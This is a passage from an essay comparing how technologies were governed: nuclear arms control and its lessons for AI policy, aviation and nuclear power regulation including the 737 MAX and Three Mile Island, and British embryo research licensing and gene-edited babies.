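chance of 80 quiet years = (1 − yearly risk)⁸⁰

A yearly risk of 3% would give a 9% chance of such a record, so the risk was probably lower. But a yearly risk of 1% would give a 45% chance, and few people would call that risk safe. The incidents are not very reassuring either. In 1979 officers checked the warning against other sensors, as their procedures required, but in 1962 the outcome may have depended on who happened to be aboard.

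The agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons look like a partial success. They could work by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, and some countries were willing to enforce the rules on others. Limits on the superpowers achieved much less, and came mostly after the weapons were entrenched. The world also did badly on Collingridge's test of keeping the ability to correct course, since no nuclear-armed country now feels able to disarm alone.

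### What the comparison with AI supports

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about governing AI and concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, which one proposal adapts by suggesting that rival states could discourage each other from racing to superhuman AI if they threatened to sabotage each other's projects. It can also provide warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that no rival will think a scheme fair if it locks in one country's lead. The plans of 1946 also make it easier to discuss drastic ideas, such as international control of the most advanced computing, because governments once seriously considered something comparable.

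Hatz's favourable verdict depends partly on which works the review includes. It covers works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and leaves out those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. It therefore probably omits some strong critics, though Hatz summarises their objections.

The comparison between nuclear and AI controls works best for materials, with advanced chips in place of enriched uranium. One of the works argues that chip inspections could work about as well as arms control inspections have, if people develop the methods in time. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find. Once someone releases a trained model, anybody can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. Many of the works express doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would succeed, because the IAEA has trouble enforcing its rules and software changes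 much faster than a stock of uranium.

Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI has also had no event like Hiroshima to produce agreement about its danger. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, a difference that may matter more. A country that can strike back after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits.

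## Civil aviation and nuclear power: two safety regulators compared

The civil nuclear industry grew out of the weapons programme, and in the United States a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had to both promote the industry and keep it safe. The Department of Commerce had done both jobs for aviation since 1926. In each industry a rare failure can kill many people. Flying became much safer while airlines grew to nearly 40 million flights a year. Nuclear power has also killed very few people for the energy it produces, but American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s.

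### Why the aviation industry wanted rules

Until 1926 no federal law stopped an American from building an aeroplane and selling rides in it. Travelling stunt pilots caused about two-thirds of the fatal crashes in 1924. Downs lists the young airlines' problems in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*: a sceptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, and no network of airports or marked routes. Federal rules could help with most of these. A licence would show passengers and insurers which pilots and aircraft were safe, and a federal agency could light the routes.

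Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called aviation the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. Downs thinks this was not quite accurate, because manufacturers distrusted one another and the industry's lobbyists seldom agreed. Several bills had already failed in Congress when President Coolidge asked a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study the subject in 1925. The board heard 99 witnesses, half of them fliers, and warned that "no solution proposed at this time can be lasting."

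Congress followed most of the board's advice on civil flying. The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the secretary of commerce to "foster air commerce". He could license pilots, set traffic rules, rate the airworthiness of aircraft and change those ratings as new information came in. He also had to investigate accidents and publish their causes. He could accept reports from qualified people employed by manufacturers, so aircraft makers could help certify their own products from the start.

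William MacCracken, a lawyer and pilot who had helped draft the Act, became the first regulator. According to *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, a history by today's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), he issued his first rules on the last day of 1926. Aircraft in interstate commerce, their pilots and their mechanics all needed licences, but those who applied by the spring could carry on as before until July. MacCracken's ties to the industry probably helped him write rules it could accept. The drawback of those ties became clear in 1930, after he had left office, when he chaired meetings at which the government decided which airlines would get its airmail routes. Most of the contracts went to three large companies, and Congress later held him in contempt for refusing to testify about it.

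Airlines had a commercial reason to want safety that the sellers of leaded petrol lacked. The likely victims of a crash were the airline's own customers, and a crash by one careless operator frightened passengers away from all airlines.

### How aviation learns from its failures

Before an American manufacturer can sell a new airliner, the FAA has to approve the design, the factory's production system and each finished aircraft. Engineers show by analysis and testing that the design can cope with the failures they have thought of, and the rest of the system exists largely to find the ones they missed.

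At first the Commerce Department investigated accidents that its own inspectors or beacons might have helped to cause. Congress was slow to fix this. It moved the work to another agency in 1940 and created the National Transportation Safety Board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, according to the board's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. In 1974 Congress made the board fully independent, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the others. The board publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Recipients have carried out 82% of the about 12,700 recommendations it has closed.

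An investigation of this kind starts only after something has gone wrong, often fatally. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators found another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and just missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning anyone else's.

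The FAA responded by paying NASA to collect confidential reports of near misses. Pilots might not confess to the FAA, which could take away their licences, but NASA had no such power. The FAA also gives people who report limited immunity from penalties. Since April 1976 NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports. Its analysts remove the names, look for hazards, and have sent over 8,150 alerts to organisations that can fix them. NASA says the reports contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at low altitude, and to collision-warning systems. NASA is assessing its own scheme, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

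This information prevents accidents only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB reported that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport but did too little with them. After a near collision in the same corridor in 2013, a local working group recommended moving the helicopter route away from the airport, but the FAA never did so, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. The NTSB included the placement of the route and the failure to act on such advice in its finding of probable cause. The regulator already had the warnings in this case, whereas in 1974 one airline's warning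 had not reached the people who needed it.

### How safe flying has become

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die on it. The MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their worldwide figures.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
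| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell about 39-fold, or by roughly 7% a year. American airlines did even better for a time. In the late 1990s the FAA set out to cut the death rate by 80% by 2007. Figures from NEXTOR (2019), an aviation research group, show the risk per flight fell by 95%, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15.

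The newest figures are a little less impressive. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports eight fatal accidents in 2025 and 394 deaths on board, compared with a five-year average of 198 deaths. More than three-quarters of those killed were on two aircraft, an Air India flight and the airliner in the Washington collision. A single year is weak evidence of a trend when accidents are this rare. Over 2021–25 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, against one for every 3.5 million in 2012–16. That is still progress, but slower than the long-run trend in deaths.

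This record is why some people want an aviation-style regulator for AI, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to regulators. Barnett suggests that better technology, training and the work of the FAA and NTSB all contributed, but the study did not try to separate their effects. One clue is that the risk per boarding in 2018–22 was 36.5 times higher in the least safe group of countries than in the safest. Airlines around the world buy from the same few manufacturers, so hardware alone cannot explain the gap. But poorer countries also tend to have older aircraft and worse airports.

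The evidence that investigating accidents makes flying safer is mixed too. IATA found that countries completed only 63% of the investigation reports they owed under international rules for accidents in 2019–23. African countries completed 19% and had the world's highest accident rate, which fits that idea. But Russia and its neighbours completed the highest share, 81%, and their accident rate was well above average. North Asia had the lowest accident rate and completed 67%.

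### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX within five months killed 346 people. The fullest public account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Most pilots did not know that the software existed.

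In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. As with TWA 514, news that an earlier crew had survived the same failure had not reached the people who needed it.

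The FAA did not ground the MAX after this crash. The agency estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it expected pilots to cope with the help of new instructions while Boeing changed the software. In March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

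Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA did much of the checking during certification. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data. Both problems were central to the two crashes, but the concerns never reached the FAA. Boeing also had test data showing that one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and the pilot had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the data and had no legal duty to do so.

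The committee's staff blamed "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They cited cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. In an internal FAA survey, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry. The report should be read with some caution because one party's staff wrote it, but the DOT Office of Inspector General, the Transportation Department's auditor, also found oversight weak. The auditor focused less on motives. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), it concluded that gaps in the FAA's guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The two explanations are compatible, because a regulator that depends on a company for information can be badly misled even if nobody at the regulator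 wants to favour the company.

Boeing was in a much better position than the regulator to understand its new software. This also complicates Figueroa and colleagues' suggestion that in aerospace the regulator could probably investigate risks more cheaply than the firm, though that may be true of wings and engines, which regulators have tested for decades.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA required simulator training before it let the MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020. In December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee describes as a response to the crashes. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS and penalizes them for pressuring employees who act for the agency.

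The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It gave back some of this power in September 2025, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for the MAX and the larger 787. It also let Boeing raise MAX production in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025), having capped it after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. The FAA argues that its inspectors do more good watching the assembly line than signing for finished aircraft. That may well be true, but MCAS was a fault in the design, which every MAX shared, and inspecting finished aircraft one at a time would not have revealed it. The new duties to disclose address what went wrong more directly.

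### The Atomic Energy Commission and Three Mile Island

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and in 1954 it told the agency to help private companies build power reactors while protecting the public from the reactors' dangers. By the early 1970s critics were complaining that the AEC was too keen on promoting reactors to be trusted with safety. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some researchers who worked on reactor safety for the AEC said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the agency assumed.

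In 1974, the same year it made the NTSB independent, Congress abolished the AEC. The AEC's research and promotion work went to a new agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and its safety work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Aviation kept some overlap between promotion and safety for much longer, since the FAA had a duty to promote flying until 1996.

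Separating the two jobs did not by itself make the NRC good at learning from incidents. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they noticed the problem in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers. No effective warning had gone out by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

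The accident released little radiation, and Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts projected deaths at zero. The accident still led the NRC to issue a long list of new requirements. Within the year, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and circulates reports of mishaps among them. The early airlines had had a similar motive to cooperate, since an accident at one company threatened the others. American reactors also later became much more reliable, with average output rising from less than 60% of capacity around 1980 to about 90% in the 2000s.

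### How many people nuclear power has killed

Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020) compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 100,000 Americans use in a year, including industrial use. Coal causes 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour and gas causes 2.8. Nuclear power causes 0.03, about the same as wind and solar.

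The nuclear figure depends on how one counts. Ritchie includes 433 deaths for Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986, and about 2,300 for Fukushima in Japan, nearly all of them from the strain of evacuation after the 2011 tsunami. Parson puts the evacuation deaths at only about fifty, but includes roughly 4,000 future cancers in the toll for Chernobyl. Taking the higher number for each accident, and the 97,000 terawatt-hours or so that reactors had produced by 2021, gives

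(4,000 + 2,300) ÷ 97,000 ≈ 0.065 deaths per terawatt-hour

This is twice Ritchie's figure and still nearly 400 times lower than coal's.

Parson illustrates the point with a thought experiment. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. In the experiment, the United States replaces those plants with Soviet reactors, along with their operators and emergency procedures, and then suffers three Chernobyls every year. About 12,000 people would die annually, slightly fewer than coal killed. Death counts omit other harms, notably the loss of the land that people had to abandon around Chernobyl. Parson also warns that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are very rare, and that stored waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain serious risks.

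### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. This collapse came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for it. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, and ordered no more for three decades.

Regulation is a more plausible cause, because the rules were tightening before the accident. In 1971 a federal court told the AEC to review each plant's environmental effects much more thoroughly, and the agency's technical requirements multiplied in the same years. New rules often applied to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. But there were other causes. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but that growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed many of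 the plants on order and cancelled many coal plants too. Interest rates also rose, which is especially bad for projects that are expensive to build and take years to earn anything.

Delay and interest make each other worse. If a builder spends money at a steady rate for T years and pays interest at rate r, then

cost at completion = overnight cost × (eʳᵀ − 1) ÷ rT

A nuclear plant's overnight cost is what it would cost without interest, as if it were built in one night. At 10% interest, a plant that takes five years to build costs 30% more than its overnight cost, and one that takes twelve years costs 93% more. A regulator can therefore make a reactor much more expensive just by delaying construction.

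Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs (construction costs excluding interest) for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much more gently in France, which built a few standard designs in large numbers, and fell in South Korea. They concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology. If so, something about the United States must have raised costs there, and regulation is an obvious possible cause. American reactors that were still unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost far more than those completed earlier. But the countries also differed in how reactors were ordered. In France one state-owned utility ordered all the reactors, while dozens of American utilities each ordered their own variation.

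Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) replied that overnight costs leave out the interest builders pay, and that nobody independent had audited the Korean figures. But including interest would also make slow American licensing look even more expensive.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the cost of American plants part by part. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first, even though practice should have made them cheaper. More than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. At recent plants, workers got as little as one-thirteenth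 as much done per hour as the industry had expected.

Regulation could be responsible for some of those soft costs, since a crew counts as unproductive while it waits for an inspector or rebuilds a wall to meet a new standard. The study cannot fully separate this effect from other causes of low productivity. But regulation does not easily explain the delays and overruns at the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC approved the design and in 2012 issued one licence covering both construction and operation, a simpler procedure that Congress and the industry had wanted for years. The reactors still started up about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost around $35 billion in total, more than twice the original estimate. The builders had started work with an unfinished design, prefabricated sections arrived with faults, and the designer, Westinghouse, went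 bankrupt halfway through.

Regulation was probably a large cause of the cost increases of the 1970s and 1980s, but not the only one, and it may no longer be the main one today. This conclusion is weaker than the popular claim that regulators killed nuclear power, but a safety agency still deserves serious criticism if it helped make one of the safest sources of electricity unaffordable.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

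Congress accepted part of this criticism in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties. The act cut the NRC's fees for developers of advanced reactors. It also told the commission to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear power.

President Trump went further in May 2025. He ordered the NRC to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, which is the basis for many of its strictest requirements. A separate order had the Department of Energy approve some test reactors without an NRC licence, aiming to have three running by 4 July 2026. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners,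 Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause.

The NRC has become faster. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commission approved construction early in 2026. By the formula above, quicker decisions should save a substantial amount of money. But if Eash-Gates and colleagues are right, most of the overruns happen on the building site, and a faster licence does little to prevent them.

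The orders also partly restore the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974. The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, is now judging the safety of reactors it wants built. A commissioner who can be fired without a stated reason may hesitate to reject a project the president favours. Managers at the FAA overruled its experts even though those experts had more protection than such a commissioner.

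### Why the two errors are hard to correct together

When a regulator is too close to an industry, the victims eventually become visible. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash, testified to Congress, which passed a new law within two years. Nobody can testify in the same way for people who died of coal smoke because a utility cancelled a reactor, and their number can only be estimated. American coal plants produced about 1,850 terawatt-hours in 2010, so the 13,200 deaths come to about seven per terawatt-hour. A large reactor that replaced coal would have prevented roughly 55 deaths that year. Some cancelled reactors would have replaced nothing, because demand for their electricity never appeared, but dozens of the cancelled reactors would have run for forty years or more.

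Separating promotion from safety makes a regulator less likely to be too lax, but may make it more likely to be too strict. After 1975 the NRC took the blame for accidents, but no agency with power over licences took the blame for reactors that were never built. MacCracken had to worry about both accidents and slow growth, because the 1926 Act told him to foster flying. The ADVANCE Act is an attempt to make the NRC somewhat more concerned about holding back nuclear power, without making it a promoter as the AEC had been.

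Aviation also gets far more practice at correcting its mistakes. Even at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, the world's airlines have about seven a year to study, along with thousands of near misses a month. Nuclear power has had three famous accidents. Its operators track small failures carefully, but with so few serious ones, regulators have little evidence for dropping a precaution. Parson accepts that such systems may "embed too much precaution", including controls that cost a lot and achieve little.

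Concurrent governance is particularly difficult with large machines. A biologist in 1978 could follow a revised NIH guideline by moving an experiment to another room, but a utility facing a new safety rule might have to break up concrete it had already poured. The NRC recognised the problem in 1985, when it began to require that most new demands on existing plants improve safety substantially and by enough to justify the cost. By then utilities had not ordered a new reactor for seven years.

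The FAA avoids most of this expense by holding a new aircraft to the rules in force when the manufacturer applied, and by letting a new version of an old design follow some of the older rules. This makes development affordable, but it also encourages manufacturers to keep modifying old designs. The MAX was the twelfth variation on the 737 of 1967. It kept an older cockpit warning system that the FAA would not have accepted in a completely new airliner, and both crews had to work out what was wrong amid multiple confusing alarms.

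## Human embryos: British licensing and the first gene-edited babies

No record can settle whether anyone should experiment on a human embryo at all, whereas regulators of aircraft and reactors can check their decisions against accident records. In 1990 Britain decided to allow embryo research under licence for the first 14 days after fertilisation, and Verity Harding uses this decision as an example of a democracy shaping a technology. Scientists who wanted to edit the genes of future children faced a weaker restraint, a professional agreement that it was too soon, and in 2018 one of them ignored it.

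### The Warnock Report

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg in the laboratory and transferring the embryo to the womb. In July 1978 an English woman, Lesley Brown, gave birth to the first IVF baby. The technique left doctors with spare embryos, and no British law governed their use. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and a developmental biologist, Anne McLaren.

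The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) described both a public feeling that events were moving too fast and "real dangers in the law intervening too fast and too extensively" where people disagreed. The committee's own members disagreed, so they looked for rules that people with opposing views could accept, rather than trying to settle when an embryo becomes a person.

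The committee wanted a time limit on research, although it admitted that development is continuous, with no single biological stopping point. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when early neural development begins. A limit based on the embryo's capacity for pain would have fallen at about three weeks or later. The committee chose 14 days, just before the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of an individual embryo's development. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that McLaren proposed this marker, and that it coincides with the last point at which an embryo can split into twins.

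Warnock later defended the choice of 14 days on practical grounds, saying "Everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*). An inspector can enforce a limit in days by checking dated records, whereas people would argue over a limit based on pain or personhood with every new experiment.

Three members still rejected all embryo research, and four others would have allowed it only on embryos left over from IVF. Cavaliere reports that critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary. Opponents of embryo research concluded that none should be allowed, and some supporters that it should continue for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive.

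### How the research survived Parliament

Parliament did not accept the limit at first. In February 1985, seven months after the report came out, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. The bill ran out of parliamentary time that June.

Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, describe what changed over the next five years. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985, so research had some oversight well before the law required it. Scientists also began lobbying, and found a weakness in Powell's position. He opposed research that destroyed embryos but approved of testing IVF embryos for genetic disease before transfer, and scientists could not develop such tests without that research. Some of his allies turned against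 the bill because it would have let doctors discard embryos with genetic defects.

Disease prevention became the campaign's main theme. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. Powell's side demanded evidence of real projects, and Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this demand helped to produce them. Five days before the deciding vote in April 1990, a London team announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing. MPs then rejected a ban in a free vote by a majority of 171, according to the figures in The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*.

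The 14-day limit cannot fully explain this, since MPs had known about it in 1985 and backed a ban anyway. It probably mattered most to people who wanted the medical benefits but feared where the research would lead, because they could vote for embryo testing without also voting to allow research on older and older embryos. No limit above zero would have reassured people who thought life was sacred from fertilisation.

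The limit also ruled out almost nothing that scientists could do at the time. Before 2016, nobody had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than seven days.

### How the licensing system works

The UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* made it a crime to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. The Act also set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects fertility clinics and approves each research project separately. Its chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, because the Warnock Committee wanted the public to trust that doctors and researchers did not control the HFEA.

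The HFEA has considerable discretion within limits set by Parliament. No licence can permit keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, or placing a human embryo in an animal. The maximum sentence is ten years for doing what no licence could authorise and two years for other unlicensed work. In ordinary practice, the risk of losing a licence may be a stronger control than these penalties, since a clinic that loses its licence cannot treat patients.

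Major changes require Parliament's approval. In December 2000, MPs voted 366 to 174 to allow research into therapies for serious diseases (Dickson, 2001). In 2005, a Commons committee found that the law and the HFEA were failing to keep pace with medicine, though it thought the foundations were sound, according to BioNews' *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*. Parliament revised the Act more thoroughly in 2008.

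Cloning exposed one of the gaps in the 1990 Act, which banned replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 put the nucleus into an unfertilised egg instead. In November 2001 a judge ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made this way, and Parliament passed an emergency ban on cloning babies within three weeks. Higher courts later overturned the ruling. A rule that names a technique is easy to bypass by accident, whereas the 14-day limit applies however scientists make the embryo.

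### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry 37 genes of their own. Children inherit these genes from their mothers, and faults in them can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. To avoid this, doctors at Newcastle fertilise both the mother's egg and a donor's. They remove the nuclear DNA from each and put the parents' DNA into the donor's egg. The child inherits the donor's healthy mitochondria, which contain about 0.1% of the child's DNA. A daughter can pass those mitochondria on, so mistakes could affect later generations.

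The 2008 revision barred clinics from using genetically altered eggs or embryos to start a pregnancy, but let ministers propose an exception for mitochondrial disease. The exception took a long time to come into use.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The HFEA licenses research on the method at Newcastle |
| 2008 | Parliament creates the power to make an exception |
| 2011–14 | Experts review the science three times for the HFEA; the Nuffield Council on Bioethics finds the method ethically acceptable; the HFEA and the government consult the public |
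| February 2015 | The Commons approves the exception by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48 |
| December 2016 | After a fourth scientific review, the HFEA lets clinics apply |
| March 2017 | The Newcastle clinic receives the first licence |
| 2018 | The HFEA approves the first patients, one by one |
| 2023 | The HFEA confirms the first births |
| July 2025 | The Newcastle team reports eight births |

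The team published its results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 22 women who had the treatment, seven had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and another was pregnant. In the babies' blood, the share of mitochondrial DNA that carried the mother's fault ranged from undetectable to 16%. Disease usually appears only at much higher levels, often around 80%. All eight were healthy at birth and developing normally. One later had a heart rhythm problem that responded to treatment, and another had seizures that stopped without treatment. The doctors had no evidence that the procedure caused either, but eight young children are too few to prove it safe.

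The process took eight years from the vote to the first confirmed births, and twenty from the first research licence to the published results. By July 2025 the HFEA had approved 35 patients, or about five a year. At that rate, starting two years earlier would have let roughly ten more women try the treatment. That is a small number, but a delay of a few years can leave a woman in her late thirties unable to try at all.

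Laboratory work published in 2016 showed that traces of faulty mitochondrial DNA carried over with the nucleus could sometimes multiply, so the HFEA's experts advised restricting treatment to women whom embryo testing was unlikely to help. A Greek trial of a similar method later supported their concern. The patients were infertile and had healthy mitochondria. In one of the six children born, the mother's mitochondrial DNA had risen from under 1% in the embryo to between 30% and 60%. If the mother had carried faulty mitochondrial DNA, that child might have been ill.

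### The dispute over the 14-day limit

In 2016 two groups kept human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and the 14-day limit began to restrict real experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' briefing *Key Messages* explains that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the embryos would die. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands has proposed 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*.

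Supporters of extending the 14-day limit want to study the third and fourth weeks, when many organs begin to form and about which little is known. The research might help to explain miscarriages and birth defects. In a public dialogue, 70 people spent 15 hours on the subject, and most supported an extension or some other change, with conditions, according to BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*. The dialogue can show how opinions develop as people learn more, but 70 people are a small sample of the country.

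Some opponents reject all embryo research. Thompson acknowledges in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* that others think scientists should first do more with the 14 days they have. Cavaliere argues that being useful and technically possible does not justify an extension, because the limit was a compromise meant to respect people who object to the research however useful it is. If Parliament moves the limit as soon as it begins to hold back research, those people may reasonably doubt that the next limit will hold.

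This is a good argument against a quick or quiet change, but a weaker one against changing the limit at all. Parliament wrote the limit and can openly revise it, and a compromise that nobody may reopen would give one generation's MPs too much power. The Nuffield Council has been reviewing the rule, and its report was expected in the autumn, according to HFEA (2026) board papers from July. The government would then have to find time for a divisive bill, which is one drawback of reserving such decisions for Parliament.

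### He Jiankui and the limits of a professional norm

CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made gene editing cheap and fairly easy after 2012. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the use. In 2017 the American academies went a little further, reporting that such editing might one day be permissible under tight restrictions and only to prevent serious disease, according to KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017).

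In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. A third child followed in 2019. He Jiankui wanted to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling the CCR5 gene. The fathers had HIV, but doctors could already prevent them from passing it on by washing the sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people, and nobody could be sure that every cell carried the same change. The experiment met neither condition of the 2015 statement.

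Chinese guidelines from 2003 barred fertility clinics from altering embryos' genes but set no criminal penalty. Investigators found that the team had forged its ethics approval. It had also sent other people to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because men with HIV could not legally have fertility treatment. Some of the medical staff did not know that the embryos had been edited. Several American scientists had heard of the plan or the pregnancy, and some advised against it, but none stopped it. They had no obvious body to report it to, and the experiment became widely known only after the twins were born.

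The pause before Asilomar had also depended on voluntary restraint, but most of the researchers involved would soon need grants from the same funders. He Jiankui was on leave from his university and said he had paid some of the costs himself, so disapproval from colleagues abroad was a weak threat.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court used a law about unqualified doctors because China had no specific offence for what he had done. Since March 2021 implanting an edited or cloned embryo has been a crime in China, with a maximum sentence of seven years, and ethical guidelines issued in 2024 repeat the ban on clinical use. China responded to the warning event, but the new law came too late to protect the three children whose genes he had changed.

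### The companies and the proposed moratorium

Private companies now want to make embryo editing safe enough to sell. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin Genomics in New York and names another company, Preventive, in San Francisco. Origin is testing its gene-editing tools on cells and donated embryos, and is not creating pregnancies. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, promises independent oversight and hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considering such experiments in people.

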